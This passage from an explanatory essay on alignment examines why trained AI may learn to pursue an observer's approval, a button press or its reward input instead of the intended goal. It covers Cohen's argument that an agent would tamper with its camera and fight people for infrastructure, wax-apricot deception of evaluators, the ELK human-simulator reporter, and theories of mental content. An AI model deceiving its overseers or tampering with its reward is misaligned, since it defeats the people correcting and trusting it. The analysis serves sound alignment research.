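| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | Tells her |
| Her beliefs, as they would be if it stayed silent | −0.1 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Her beliefs, as they would be if it told her | 0.9 | 1 | Stays silent |
| Only her wants | 0.9 | 0 | Tells her |

The third row discourages honest advice, even though its default of a well-informed person looks like a sensible repair. The AI plans as if she already knew when the shop closes, so it sees no point in telling her. The fourth row restores the honest advice but also gives the AI credit for lies. If she had no plans to go out, the AI could get her to the shop by falsely telling her that a doctor recommends apricots, and the calculation would count the resulting apricot in full.

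The method does even worse when the payoff depends on whether the observer presses the button. If the default is an empty plate, the calculation holds her belief at "empty". A real apricot and a wax one then both score 0, because either could get her to press only by changing what she believes. This removes the AI's reason to deceive her, but also its reason to do the work. Holding beliefs fixed makes sense only if the task can succeed without changing them.

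Demski raises two further objections to deleting manipulative paths. He doesn't know how to tell which paths are manipulative, and he expects the edited model to produce strange plans. In his example, Ben and Sally are in the same room, hear the same messages and are equally easy to manipulate. The AI must not manipulate Sally, so it plans as if she were immune. If it praises plums, it may expect Ben to take the plum and Sally the apricot, and then find both reaching for the plum.

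Demski's other worry is that the result depends heavily on what the AI expects itself to do. If people adopt any value the AI suggests, and the AI deletes its influence on them, the wishes it serves will be a mixture of everything it might have told them to want. If it would have recommended plums with probability 0.7 and apricots with probability 0.3, it will treat them as probably wanting plums.

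Modeling the person in more detail might avoid some of this. Designers could try to cut the path through false beliefs and keep the path through true ones, or protect a person's wants from pressure while still letting them change through learning. They would then need a causal model with a separate node for each of these, and a way to observe them. Farquhar and colleagues list both among the method's practical difficulties, and call deciding what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical choice. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI's own model may not separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. Experiments alone can measure the effects only over a single time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions to measure them over longer periods.

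So the method suits cases where designers are willing to give up any gain from changing a person's mind, such as when a recommender could shift its users' political views. A tutor is supposed to change the pupil's beliefs, so its designers still have to say which changes they want.

### The regress of observers

If an AI can deceive or coerce one evaluator, adding another may not help. In Arbital's strawberry example, the AI could get around an observer who has an override button, and Yudkowsky suggests that the same would happen with every observer added after her.

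In the diagram, each new observer adds a path from the AI's action through her beliefs and her override button to the payoff. The AI has the same kind of reason to deceive each observer, so adding observers can make tampering harder but doesn't remove the incentive.

How much harder extra observers make deception depends on the AI's ability and on how independent the observers are. Suppose an approved plate is worth 1 to the AI. Honest work takes 0.3 in effort, for a net payoff of 0.7. A wax apricot takes 0.05 in effort and deceives each observer independently with probability 0.9, and any observer can veto it. Its average net payoff is 0.85 with one observer, 0.76 with two and about 0.68 with three, so honest work becomes the better choice at three observers. If the AI improves until it deceives each observer with probability 0.99, the designers need 29 observers to make honest work the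 better choice.

These figures assume that the observers make independent mistakes. If they all look at the same plate from the same side of the table, a wax apricot that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, so adding more observers helps very little. Giving them different evidence helps more. Someone who watches the first observer instead of the plate may notice a locked door or an unexplained change of staff. Someone who cuts the fruit open will find the wax, though a more capable AI might then put an apricot stone inside it.

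## Whether examples can separate the intended cause from its later effects

An extra observer helps only if her verdict depends on something that the AI can't easily fake. Designers meet a similar problem earlier, when they teach the AI its goal. Suppose the intended target is the apricot on the plate, and they show the AI a thousand plates, with a button press for each one that holds an apricot. Every label reaches the AI through the button, so the AI has to work out which cause of the press the designers meant.

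Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* and the discussion under it describe a goal concept as a rule that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and the agent tries to bring about the positive ones. The article assumes that people know well enough what a strawberry is, as long as nobody is trying to fool them, so the remaining problem is to communicate the concept to the agent.

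### Pointing at a strawberry

In Yudkowsky's strawberry article on Arbital, two people label the examples. One chooses objects and puts them in front of the camera, and the other presses a button when she sees a strawberry.

1. The labels come out of a chain of causes that runs from the farm to the strawberry, to the person who places it, to the judgement of the person who watches, and to the button.
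2. The AI looks for the concept that best predicts the labels.
3. A concept about a late link takes account of everything earlier that affects that link. A concept about an early link can't take account of what goes wrong afterwards.
4. So once the AI understands the later links well enough, the best predictor is "whatever makes the button go down".

To illustrate the third step, suppose the watcher slips on a banana peel and her hand comes down on the button while a scarf is in view. Neither facts about strawberries and farms nor her beliefs explain this label, because she never took the scarf for a strawberry. An AI can predict it only by noticing that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. Similarly, if a few convincing fakes get into the training set, the AI will predict the labels better by modeling what makes a person believe she is looking at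 a strawberry.

Information theory gives the third step an exact form. If the plate affects the button only through the observer's judgement, then

H(press | judgement) ≤ H(press | plate)

where H is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the press. Somebody who knows her judgement is never worse placed to predict the press than somebody who knows only what is on the plate. The two do equally well if, for example, she never misjudges a plate.

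The argument applies only to an AI that understands the later links in the causal chain. An AI that knows a lot about fruit and little about people would take the fruit as its target and behave well throughout its development. If it later came to understand the observer's psychology, it would gain the concept that fits the examples better just when it was also more capable of acting on that concept.

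### What ten mistakes cost

A simple hypothesis that fits the labels slightly worse than a complex one can still be more probable. If a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits, then each hypothesis has a total of L bits plus log₂(1/p) bits for every label to which it gave probability p. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable.

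Suppose the AI has 1,000 labels and 10 of them are mistaken. The hypothesis "there is an apricot on the plate, and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong" has a cost of

990 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 14.4 + 66.4 ≈ 81 bits

A hypothesis that predicts every press with certainty needs no extra bits to encode the presses. The apricot hypothesis is therefore favoured only if its description is more than 81 bits shorter. If it is 100 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are 2^19, or about half a million to one. If it is 60 bits shorter, the odds against it are about two million to one. Listing which ten labels were wrong takes about 78 bits, which is close to 81.

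| Labels | Mistaken labels | Cost of the apricot hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 81 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 808 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 81,000 bits |

If the error rate stays the same, the intended concept's penalty for label errors grows with the number of labels, while the length of the competing hypothesis doesn't. So collecting more labels of the same quality makes the intended concept less likely to be learned, while collecting more accurate labels makes it more likely.

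A hypothesis that predicts every press is an extreme case, though. Some slips have no cause that the AI could observe, and these count equally against every hypothesis, so only regular mistakes help the AI single out a link nearer the button. Suppose wax apricots deceived the observer in six of the ten mistakes and the other four were unpredictable slips. The hypothesis "she believes there is an apricot on the plate" then leaves only four labels unexplained and needs about 38 bits to encode them, so its advantage over the apricot hypothesis is 43 bits rather than 81.

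A full description of human psychology would take far more than 81 bits, which seems to favour the apricot. But an AI that already models people for other purposes needs only enough extra bits to pick out one part of that model, which could be few. Whether the apricot hypothesis wins therefore depends on what the AI has already learned, as well as on the labels.

### A hypothesis that no label can contradict

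Unlike the banana-peel argument, Demski's argument in *Stable Pointers to Value II* doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. In his bridge-building example, people supply all the labels, so one possible hypothesis is always that "a bridge" means the physical situations that people recorded as training examples for this system and labelled as bridges. This hypothesis fits the data at least as well as the intended concept does, and it fits perfectly even when the labellers err.

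Designers usually rule out a wrong hypothesis by adding a counterexample, such as a video of a bridge with a negative label. This doesn't work against Demski's hypothesis, because any example they add becomes another recorded situation with the label they gave it. To contradict the hypothesis, they would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

One reader asked whether this was like overfitting, as when a system learns that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. Designers can catch that mistake by testing on examples they kept out of training, since a single positively labelled performance in a blue room would expose it. The same test can't rule out Demski's hypothesis, because somebody has labelled those examples too, and the hypothesis fits them.

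Careful labelling can therefore at best make the apricot hypothesis fit the examples as well as its rival does, as in the first row of the table, and only the prior can then favor one over the other. Another reader pointed out that if the prior favored the wrong one, the AI might learn the category "things that cause a person to include them among the examples" and create stimuli that would hack that person's brain if she were alive to see them. Demski replied that he also felt there should be some way to explain the mistake to the system, but that fixing such failures seems to require changing the feedback loop.

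### The box and the camera

An AI that can act may run experiments to find out what its labels mean. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that the agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If its designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

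In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The box rules out errors in measuring what is good, so anything that still goes wrong has another cause.

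The agent has two models of its reward. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit past rewards equally well, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the distal model. It then gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from ever interfering.

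The test would give the same result for any pair of links in the chain. If the agent changes the later link and leaves the earlier one alone, the label changes. If it changes the earlier link and holds the later one fixed, the label stays the same. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the strawberry article on Arbital. An AI that is unsure whether a positive label means "she thinks this is a strawberry" or "the button went down" might test this by pressing the button while she is looking at something else. It would get a positive label, because it reads the result of the experiment from the button.

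The agent's experiment correctly shows that button presses cause its rewards. The agent goes wrong when it concludes that presses are therefore what it is meant to bring about. The AI in an assistance game doesn't draw that conclusion, because its designers have given it a model in which a press is only evidence of what a person wants. But no experiment on the button could correct that model if it were wrong.

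Labelling the paper trick as wrong during training, as one of the interviewers suggested, doesn't help much either. Cohen imagined doing this with a button that tells the agent to disregard a reward. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the disregard button", which still fits all the data. Cohen allows that enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model so long that the agent never considers it, and he would like somebody to find out whether they do.

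### Six assumptions

The argument that this ends in catastrophe rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The last column lists cases where each assumption might fail, most of which Cohen suggests himself.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person | A narrow task in which it never has to learn what counts as success |
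| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | An agent that its designers have made pessimistic about anything new |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | A chess program, for which a chessboard is far simpler than a planet with a computer on it |
| 4 | It can tell the two models apart by an experiment that is cheap according to both | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
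| 5 | If nobody could find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | An agent that is only about as capable as people |

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the experiment and adopts the proximal model. If the other two also hold, it ends up in a struggle with people over energy and infrastructure, which it wants for protecting its reward and they want for things like growing food. Cohen doubts that a less capable agent would try to tamper with its reward, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything alarming, so tampering would be a bad way to earn reward over the long term.

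A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step by honest work, and would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera image if the proximal model is true. One test costs it a step's work. If it gives the proximal model a probability p and has T steps left, the test is worth running when

p × 0.1 × (T − 1) > 0.9

At p = 0.5, twenty steps are enough. At p = one in a million, the agent needs about nine million steps. If its prior were 81 bits against the proximal model, it would need about 2 × 10^25 steps, so it would never try. Assumption 3 is therefore a claim about description length, which also decided the case of the mistaken labels.

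Cohen expects that length to be small for useful agents. An AI that works in the economy has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so "the number the camera sees" adds little to its model of the world. He also expects developers to build many advanced agents on ready-made world models. He thinks an agent biased strongly enough to dismiss the proximal model would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas too, and so be less competent.

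He gives odds for each assumption and describes those odds as biased towards optimism. For example, he allows a 25 per cent chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35 per cent of the advanced agents run by people who take no care to avoid the assumptions, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. He estimates a 10 per cent chance that every one of these agents breaks some assumption. His overall figure, at least a 39 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, also depends on guesses about whether a dozen or so governments would pass and enforce suitable laws. These numbers are personal judgements, and nobody has tested the underlying argument on an agent as advanced as the ones it describes.

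### Learning from the score without wanting it

The most serious criticism, which concerns assumption 1, is that an agent may know exactly where its reward comes from and still not pursue it. The interviewers on Hear This Idea put a version of this criticism to Cohen and associated it with the researcher Alex Turner. On this view, training uses reward to select among agents, and the resulting agents need not want reward.

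Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out in its first few plays of each game what raises the score, and then do that. He concludes that such an agent is trying to maximise its score, whatever else one says about its motives. He also concludes that anyone who thinks an agent could collect reward with superhuman skill without trying to do so needs very strong evidence.

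The example shows that the agent must treat the score as evidence of success, but not that it must care about the score once the score stops being good evidence. Somebody who learns the rules of a game by watching the score may have no interest in a score she got by cheating. She would behave just like a score-maximiser until she had a chance to cheat, so we can't tell the two apart from the first 50 rounds.

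Cohen comes close to granting this. He notes that where he would say a chess program believes reward comes from winning at chess, others would say it simply wants to win, and he thinks the two descriptions amount to the same thing. But he adds that this outcome requires an enormous bias in favour of the distal model, and that his description makes the need for such a bias easier to see. The disagreement is then about whether training produces that bias in real systems.

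### Keeping the observer out of the concept

If the prior has to determine whether the system learns the intended cause or a later effect, designers could try to shape the prior. The strawberry article on Arbital suggests an algorithm that first learns a causal model of the scene and then looks for a simple, direct relation between the strawberry and the labels. The designers would forbid relations that pass through the observer's psychology or the force on the button. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could start on this with existing machine learning.

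He also expects a capable AI to get around the ban on referring to the observer, because it can still learn complicated properties of the object. In the apricot scene, it might learn a long list of facts about shape, colour and sheen that are exactly the ones that satisfy her. Its concept would then refer only to the object, and a sufficiently good wax apricot would still count.

One remedy is to limit the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned "apricot" well enough. Suppose the concept takes 200 bits and the limit is 220. Adding a list of surface details that saved 43 bits on the labels but took 60 bits to write down would exceed the limit. But the limit also excludes true refinements, such as how to recognise an unusual variety of apricot. And description length depends on the AI's vocabulary, so an AI that later acquires a short way to express "looks right to her" could fit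 that concept under the limit.

Yudkowsky also mentions that an algorithm might detect when its description of the fruit starts to include facts that belong in its description of the observer, or might be built to collect everything it infers about her in one place. He considers the problem difficult but not impossible. To study it, he proposes a toy environment that resembles his test in which the range of action widens, but adds a simulated observer who makes systematic mistakes. Some patterns in her behavior would appear only after training.

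Designers can also accept that the AI hasn't identified the right concept and limit it to cases where all the candidate concepts agree. This approach, called conservatism, would have the AI reach its goal in ways as similar as possible to the positive examples. If the person in training always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the AI buys the same brand from the same shop, so it has no occasion to make a plastic fruit or run to the button. However, the AI can't find better ways of doing the job, and somebody still has to define similarity so that a plastic fruit counts as very different from a real one.

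### Asking which one was meant

An AI that notices that several concepts fit its examples could ask people which one they meant. It has to ask in words, or by describing a possible case in detail, because trying the case out would again give the answer that favours the button. Demski's invented cases are one way to do this.

Counting bits shows why examples can separate the apricot hypothesis from the button hypothesis. Suppose both allow for a 1 per cent error rate, so that each wrong prediction counts equally against either one. The ten mistaken presses count against the apricot hypothesis. If people then say that there is an apricot on a plate in an empty house with no button, that answer counts against the button hypothesis. Eleven such answers outweigh the ten mistakes if the two hypotheses started out equally probable.

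People's answers about imaginary cases are not evidence against the hypothesis that the goal is whatever people say about such cases, and any regular mistake they make about imaginary fruit is evidence for it. The method may still be worthwhile, because the AI would have to tamper with a whole practice of answering questions rather than one button.

### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches (myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning) and their biggest concerns about each. In the essay and the interview, Cohen explains most of the approaches by saying which assumption each one breaks.

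A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, breaks assumption 4, since an experiment uses up a large part of the time it cares about. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that an agent with a one-hour horizon probably couldn't take over the world in time, but that it might be able to break the clock within an hour and a half, so that the hour never ended. Designers would therefore need to consider how long it would take the agent to break the clock.

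Cohen is more confident about a myopic agent that is locked in a room with its operator. The agent can only display text, and it stops caring about reward when the operator opens the door. If the engineers build the room properly, nothing the agent does can reach the outside world while it still cares, so assumption 5 fails. The agent might flatter or manipulate the operator to get better ratings, but Cohen thinks the damage would be limited to the operator's brain and that designers could tinker until the answers became useful. The agent can only be useful through what the operator understands, which limits how much it can do.

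An imitation learner tries to behave as a person would, so it has no incentive to seize its reward. But developers may want more than imitations of people. Quantilization is a compromise in which an agent pursues a goal but stays close to the actions the imitator rates as plausible. In his essay, Cohen worries that this either limits the agent's ability or still allows extreme actions, because in an unfamiliar situation the imitator rates many different human actions as plausible, and a strong quantilizer can pick the most extreme of them.

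The risk-averse agent keeps many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. For any radically new plan, some model will predict disaster, so the agent sticks to familiar plans. Cohen has constructed such an agent in theory, and it violates assumption 2. At the time of the interview, he was trying to build a practical version, but something in it wasn't working.

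Inverse reinforcement learning learns from people's choices instead of rewards, but Cohen doesn't think the kind of information matters most. Demonstrations and comparisons also reach the agent through a physical process, and an agent that has to learn its own model of the world can suppose that its goal is to control that process. The same objection applies to rewarding the agent for how good the world would be after an imagined sequence of actions. The person assigning the value sees only the actions and the resulting observations. If the sequence secretly launches another AI while the observations look normal, she will rate it highly.

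Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about reward function tampering. He thinks it is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model, because designers who give the agent a known reward function need not let it model that function as something its actions could change. Input tampering is still a problem, and he thinks that computing reward from the agent's beliefs solves it only if designers can write an accurate world model by hand. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about learned models.

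### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity appears when people only want an AI to answer a question. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report facts that it represents but that don't show on camera. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

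Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look good too. But the model predicted those videos correctly, so it must have represented the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If its answers were honest, people could reject such sequences without understanding how the tampering worked.

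They imagine that the model and the person each have a network of linked variables. The model might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two different reporters could then emerge from training:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| How it answers | It converts the model's variables into the person's | It works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions |
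| Simple scene that people understand | Right | Right |
| Scene where a person mislabels the training example | Disagrees with the label | Agrees with the label |
| Hidden tampering with the camera | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is safe" |

The human simulator corresponds to the hypothesis "the observer believes there is an apricot", and the direct translator to "there is an apricot". Any human mistake in the training data makes the simulator fit better, as in the banana-peel argument. Without mistakes, the two fit equally well, and Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which one training would find.

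*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any case where it fails. Even an unlikely case counts, because the goal is a method that works however capable the AI becomes. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels herself. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it.

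The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks all one hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it fails later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder can then use AI assistants to expand human knowledge until people understand such attacks. But learning by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, may take less computation than learning by anything like science, so an AI given the same amount of computation could stay ahead of people. If people instead adopt the best predictive model that computation can find, it may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they won't know how to use it to label examples. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough in the worst case and that designers need something that makes training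 prefer the translator. Yudkowsky also concludes that the result depends on the prior, meaning which hypotheses the learner favors before it sees any data.

Cohen reaches a similar position in his essay on AIs restricted to true statements. An AI that learns truth from labelled statements may instead learn "what a person would judge to be true" or "what somebody marks as true on a keyboard". Designers could label only statements they are sure of and let the AI say only what is true under every surviving hypothesis. But one surviving hypothesis might be that "true" means "obvious and familiar", and then the AI could never tell them that an unfamiliar plan is safe. Cohen treats a single wrong label as enough to eliminate the honest hypothesis. This is too strict, because a learner that allows for errors would only treat the label as evidence against that hypothesis.

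The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest it ran for solutions to this problem, gives an honourable mention to rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. It considers two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator gives the same answers in both because it depends only on what a person would see, while a direct translator's answers can differ. Rewarding the difference would favour the translator over a pure simulator, but a reporter could also earn that reward by changing its answers in the wrong direction or in response to something irrelevant.

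Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that researchers were still working on the problem's foundations in 2026.

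## What makes an inner state refer to a distant thing

An honest reporter in the vault example would translate the model's own variable for the diamond into words. That assumes some state inside the model is about the diamond rather than the pattern of light the diamond sends to a camera. Philosophers of mind have argued over the same question for animals and people since the late 1970s. They want to explain why a brain state is about one thing rather than another, without assuming that somebody outside the brain interprets it.

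### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. When a fly passes, light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina, and nerve signals put its brain into a state that triggers the snap. Most people would say that this state is about the fly, or about food. But the retinal image also causes the state, and does so more directly than the fly. The distal content problem is to explain why the state is about something out in the world rather than the retinal image, where "content" means what a state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a human example. Somebody who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance. If she represented only a pattern of firings in her retinas, she wouldn't try to walk over and sit on the chair.

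The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. This works for photographs: a photo shows Judy and not her identical twin because Judy stood in front of the camera. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists cases where the theory fails for thoughts. A dog causes a retinal image, which causes the state, so both the dog and the image qualify as the state's content. A fox in poor light can also cause the state, so the theory can't count taking the fox for a dog as a mistake. Allowing only causes that operate in good light and at close range would exclude the fox, but not the retinal image, because a dog in good light still produces one. Statistical correlation can't single out the dog either, because the dog, the light it reflects and the retinal image nearly always occur together.

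In the apricot scene, suppose that training with the button has given the AI an inner state, A, that switches on when there is an apricot on the plate and makes the AI stop fetching fruit. Two causal chains connect the apricot to A. In the first, light from the apricot produces a camera image, which switches A on. The second runs through the reward channel, where the observer's press strengthens the connections that were active in the AI. A could therefore refer to the apricot, to the image that switches A on, or to the press that trained it.

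### Many routes to one cause

In Fred Dretske's theory, a state indicates a condition if, given the state and particular background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it wouldn't if squirrels also rang doorbells. A state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited it to indicate that condition. It can then misrepresent the condition, because it can fail to do what it was recruited to do.

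Dretske saw that appealing to evolved function didn't solve the problem of distance. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This seems to be an error about oxygen, but the magnets indicate low oxygen only by indicating the local magnetic field. Evolution therefore selected them for both, and they indicated the field correctly. Giving the bacteria a light sensor wouldn't help, because their inner state could then be about "this magnetic field or that dim light".

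In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's inner states have determinate content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearby signals would then cover every way of detecting it, and the ways would have only the distant thing in common. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so a complete list does exist. The requirement would also deny content to innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

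With a single camera, A indicates the image as well as it indicates the apricot, so Dretske's theory gives no reason to say that A refers to the apricot rather than the image. Adding a scale and a smell sensor gives the same result as the bacteria's light sensor, unless the AI can also keep learning new ways to recognise apricots. If its developers freeze its weights after training, Loewer's objection applies from then on.

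The observer's mistakes cause another difficulty. Suppose she pressed the button for a few wax apricots in training, and A learned to switch on for them too. Then A never indicated apricots in Dretske's strict sense, because it could be on when there was no apricot. Adding sensors doesn't solve this, because the AI keeps the routes that lead to presses, and those routes have in common that the observer accepts the object.

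Jerry Fodor objected to any theory that relies on a training period. Suppose a pupil learns to recognise dogs, and the day after her lessons end she mistakes a fox for one. She would have reacted the same way had she seen the fox during the lessons, so the lessons might as well have taught her "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs would rely on someone else's intentions, which the theory is supposed to do without. The apricot designers can likewise appeal to their own intentions when they call the AI wrong about a wax apricot, but those intentions don't show that the AI's state is about the real fruit.

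### Which connection depends on which

Fodor's own theory uses the fact that mistakes depend on correct uses. If dogs stopped putting people into the dog state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still produce it if nobody ever mistook a fox for one. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. A state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round. The dependence must hold at a single time, so how the connections came about doesn't matter.

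This last condition excludes the button from A's content. A responds to apricots because of past presses, but if the engineers removed the button today, apricots would still switch A on.

The camera image is harder to exclude. If every apricot turned blue, apricots would no longer produce the orange image, but that image would still switch A on. If instead the image stopped switching A on, apricots would stop doing so too. The apricot's connection to A therefore depends on the image's connection, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions A means the image. With three sensors, the apricot's connection to A doesn't depend on any single reading, because apricots could still switch A on through the other two. The readings' connections to A don't depend on the apricot's either, because the readings would still switch A on if apricots no longer produced them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of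 Philosophy notes for sight and hearing, there may then be no connection on which all the others depend, in which case A would have no content.

Two further objections apply to brains and networks alike. An electrode can produce a brain state, and an engineer can switch A on by writing a number into the network, so some causes don't depend on the supposed content. It is also unclear why foxes' ability to cause the state should depend on dogs' ability to cause it, unless the state already means "dog", which is what the theory was meant to explain.

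### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan determines a state's content by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, the prey-catching system uses the visual state to aim the tongue. This helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the state's content is "frog food" rather than the retinal image. The state didn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

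Critics reply that a frog could catch food only when light from the prey reached its eyes, so the conditions for success seem to include the light and the image. They also seem to include that the fly wasn't infected and that no crow was nearby.

In the AI, the consumer of A is the part of the network that stops the search for fruit. Training kept this part because button presses followed when it ended the search. If the observer never made a mistake, the apricot, her approval, the press and the stored number were all present each time. If she sometimes pressed for wax, success didn't require an apricot, and if she once pressed by accident, it didn't require her approval either. The stored number was present every time, because training used it to change the weights. Of the four theories, Millikan's therefore gives the strongest reason to think that training with a button makes the button,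 or the number behind it, the content of A. This result doesn't extend to the frog, because natural selection favored frogs that were fed, and there was no evaluator to deceive.

An example by Paul Pietroski makes this result look less natural. He imagines the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly run into a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag there. Similarly, Millikan's theory could imply that an AI's state is about button presses even if the AI had never seen a button and simply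 went wherever it saw small orange spheres.

### What the mechanism responds to

Karen Neander instead bases a state's content on what the mechanism that produces it was selected to respond to. A mechanism can have been selected only for responses it was able to make. The frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so the content of its visual state is something like "small, dark and moving", which Neander thinks also suits the scientific study of frog vision. She argues that the state is about the thing in front of the frog rather than the retinal image because the visual system responds to the image as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

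For the apricot AI, this rule excludes the camera image. It also excludes the button if A switches on before the press, since the network couldn't have learned to respond to a press that hadn't happened yet. That would change if the AI received the stored number as an input, or if its camera showed the observer's finger on the button.

This leaves A referring to a thing on the plate, but not necessarily to an apricot. If the camera responds only to shape and colour, A means something like "small, round and orange", and applying it to a wax apricot isn't a mistake. Extra sensors help more on this theory than on the others. An AI that can also weigh, smell and cut the fruit can learn to respond to more of what distinguishes apricots from copies. But it will learn this only if training rewards the distinction, which won't happen if the observer accepts wax copies.

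### Identical machines with different pasts

Dretske, Millikan and Neander make content depend on history. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of Davidson that forms when particles happen to collide in a swamp. Swampman talks and acts like Davidson, but he has no evolutionary or personal history, so on these theories his states aren't about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), in discussing Nicholas Shea's work, explains that such a system's states can acquire content once it starts learning from feedback.

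Something similar could happen with AIs. Suppose two laboratories, by an unlikely coincidence, train networks with identical weights. In the first laboratory, the observer judged the fruit by eye, and in the second she cut each one open. On Millikan's theory, state A could be about the observer's approval in the first network and about apricots in the second. But both networks would do the same things in every situation, including one where the button was within reach.

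Defenders of historical theories answer that biology also classifies things by their history, as when it groups animals into species. That may be a good reason to accept their account of meaning, but a designer who wants to predict what an AI will do has to know how it works now. The AI's training history is evidence about that, because training produced the weights, but the same history could have produced any of several different networks.

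### The words of a language model

Philosophers have recently applied these theories to language models, mostly to ask whether the models refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts answering in their place. The octopus knows nothing about coconuts, so its messages about them seem to mean something only to the castaways.

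Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, especially those trained further on people's ratings, are better placed to have inner states that refer to the world. For them, a model's inner states must carry information about the world and have a selection history that gives them this function. Adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient, because linking a word to a picture only links two things inside the system. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that ratings might matter because predicting the next word is a task about relations between words, while a rater can be asked whether a statement is true. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

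Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, it remains open which link in the causal chain the states are about. A rater who marks "there is an apricot on the plate" as true is in the same position as the observer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, according to Shea's theory, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to reinforce the behaviour. The rater's approval therefore counts as a success even when she is wrong. In a common form of this training, a separate network also learns to predict the ratings and supplies the number that reinforces the behaviour, so that number is another candidate for what the states are about.

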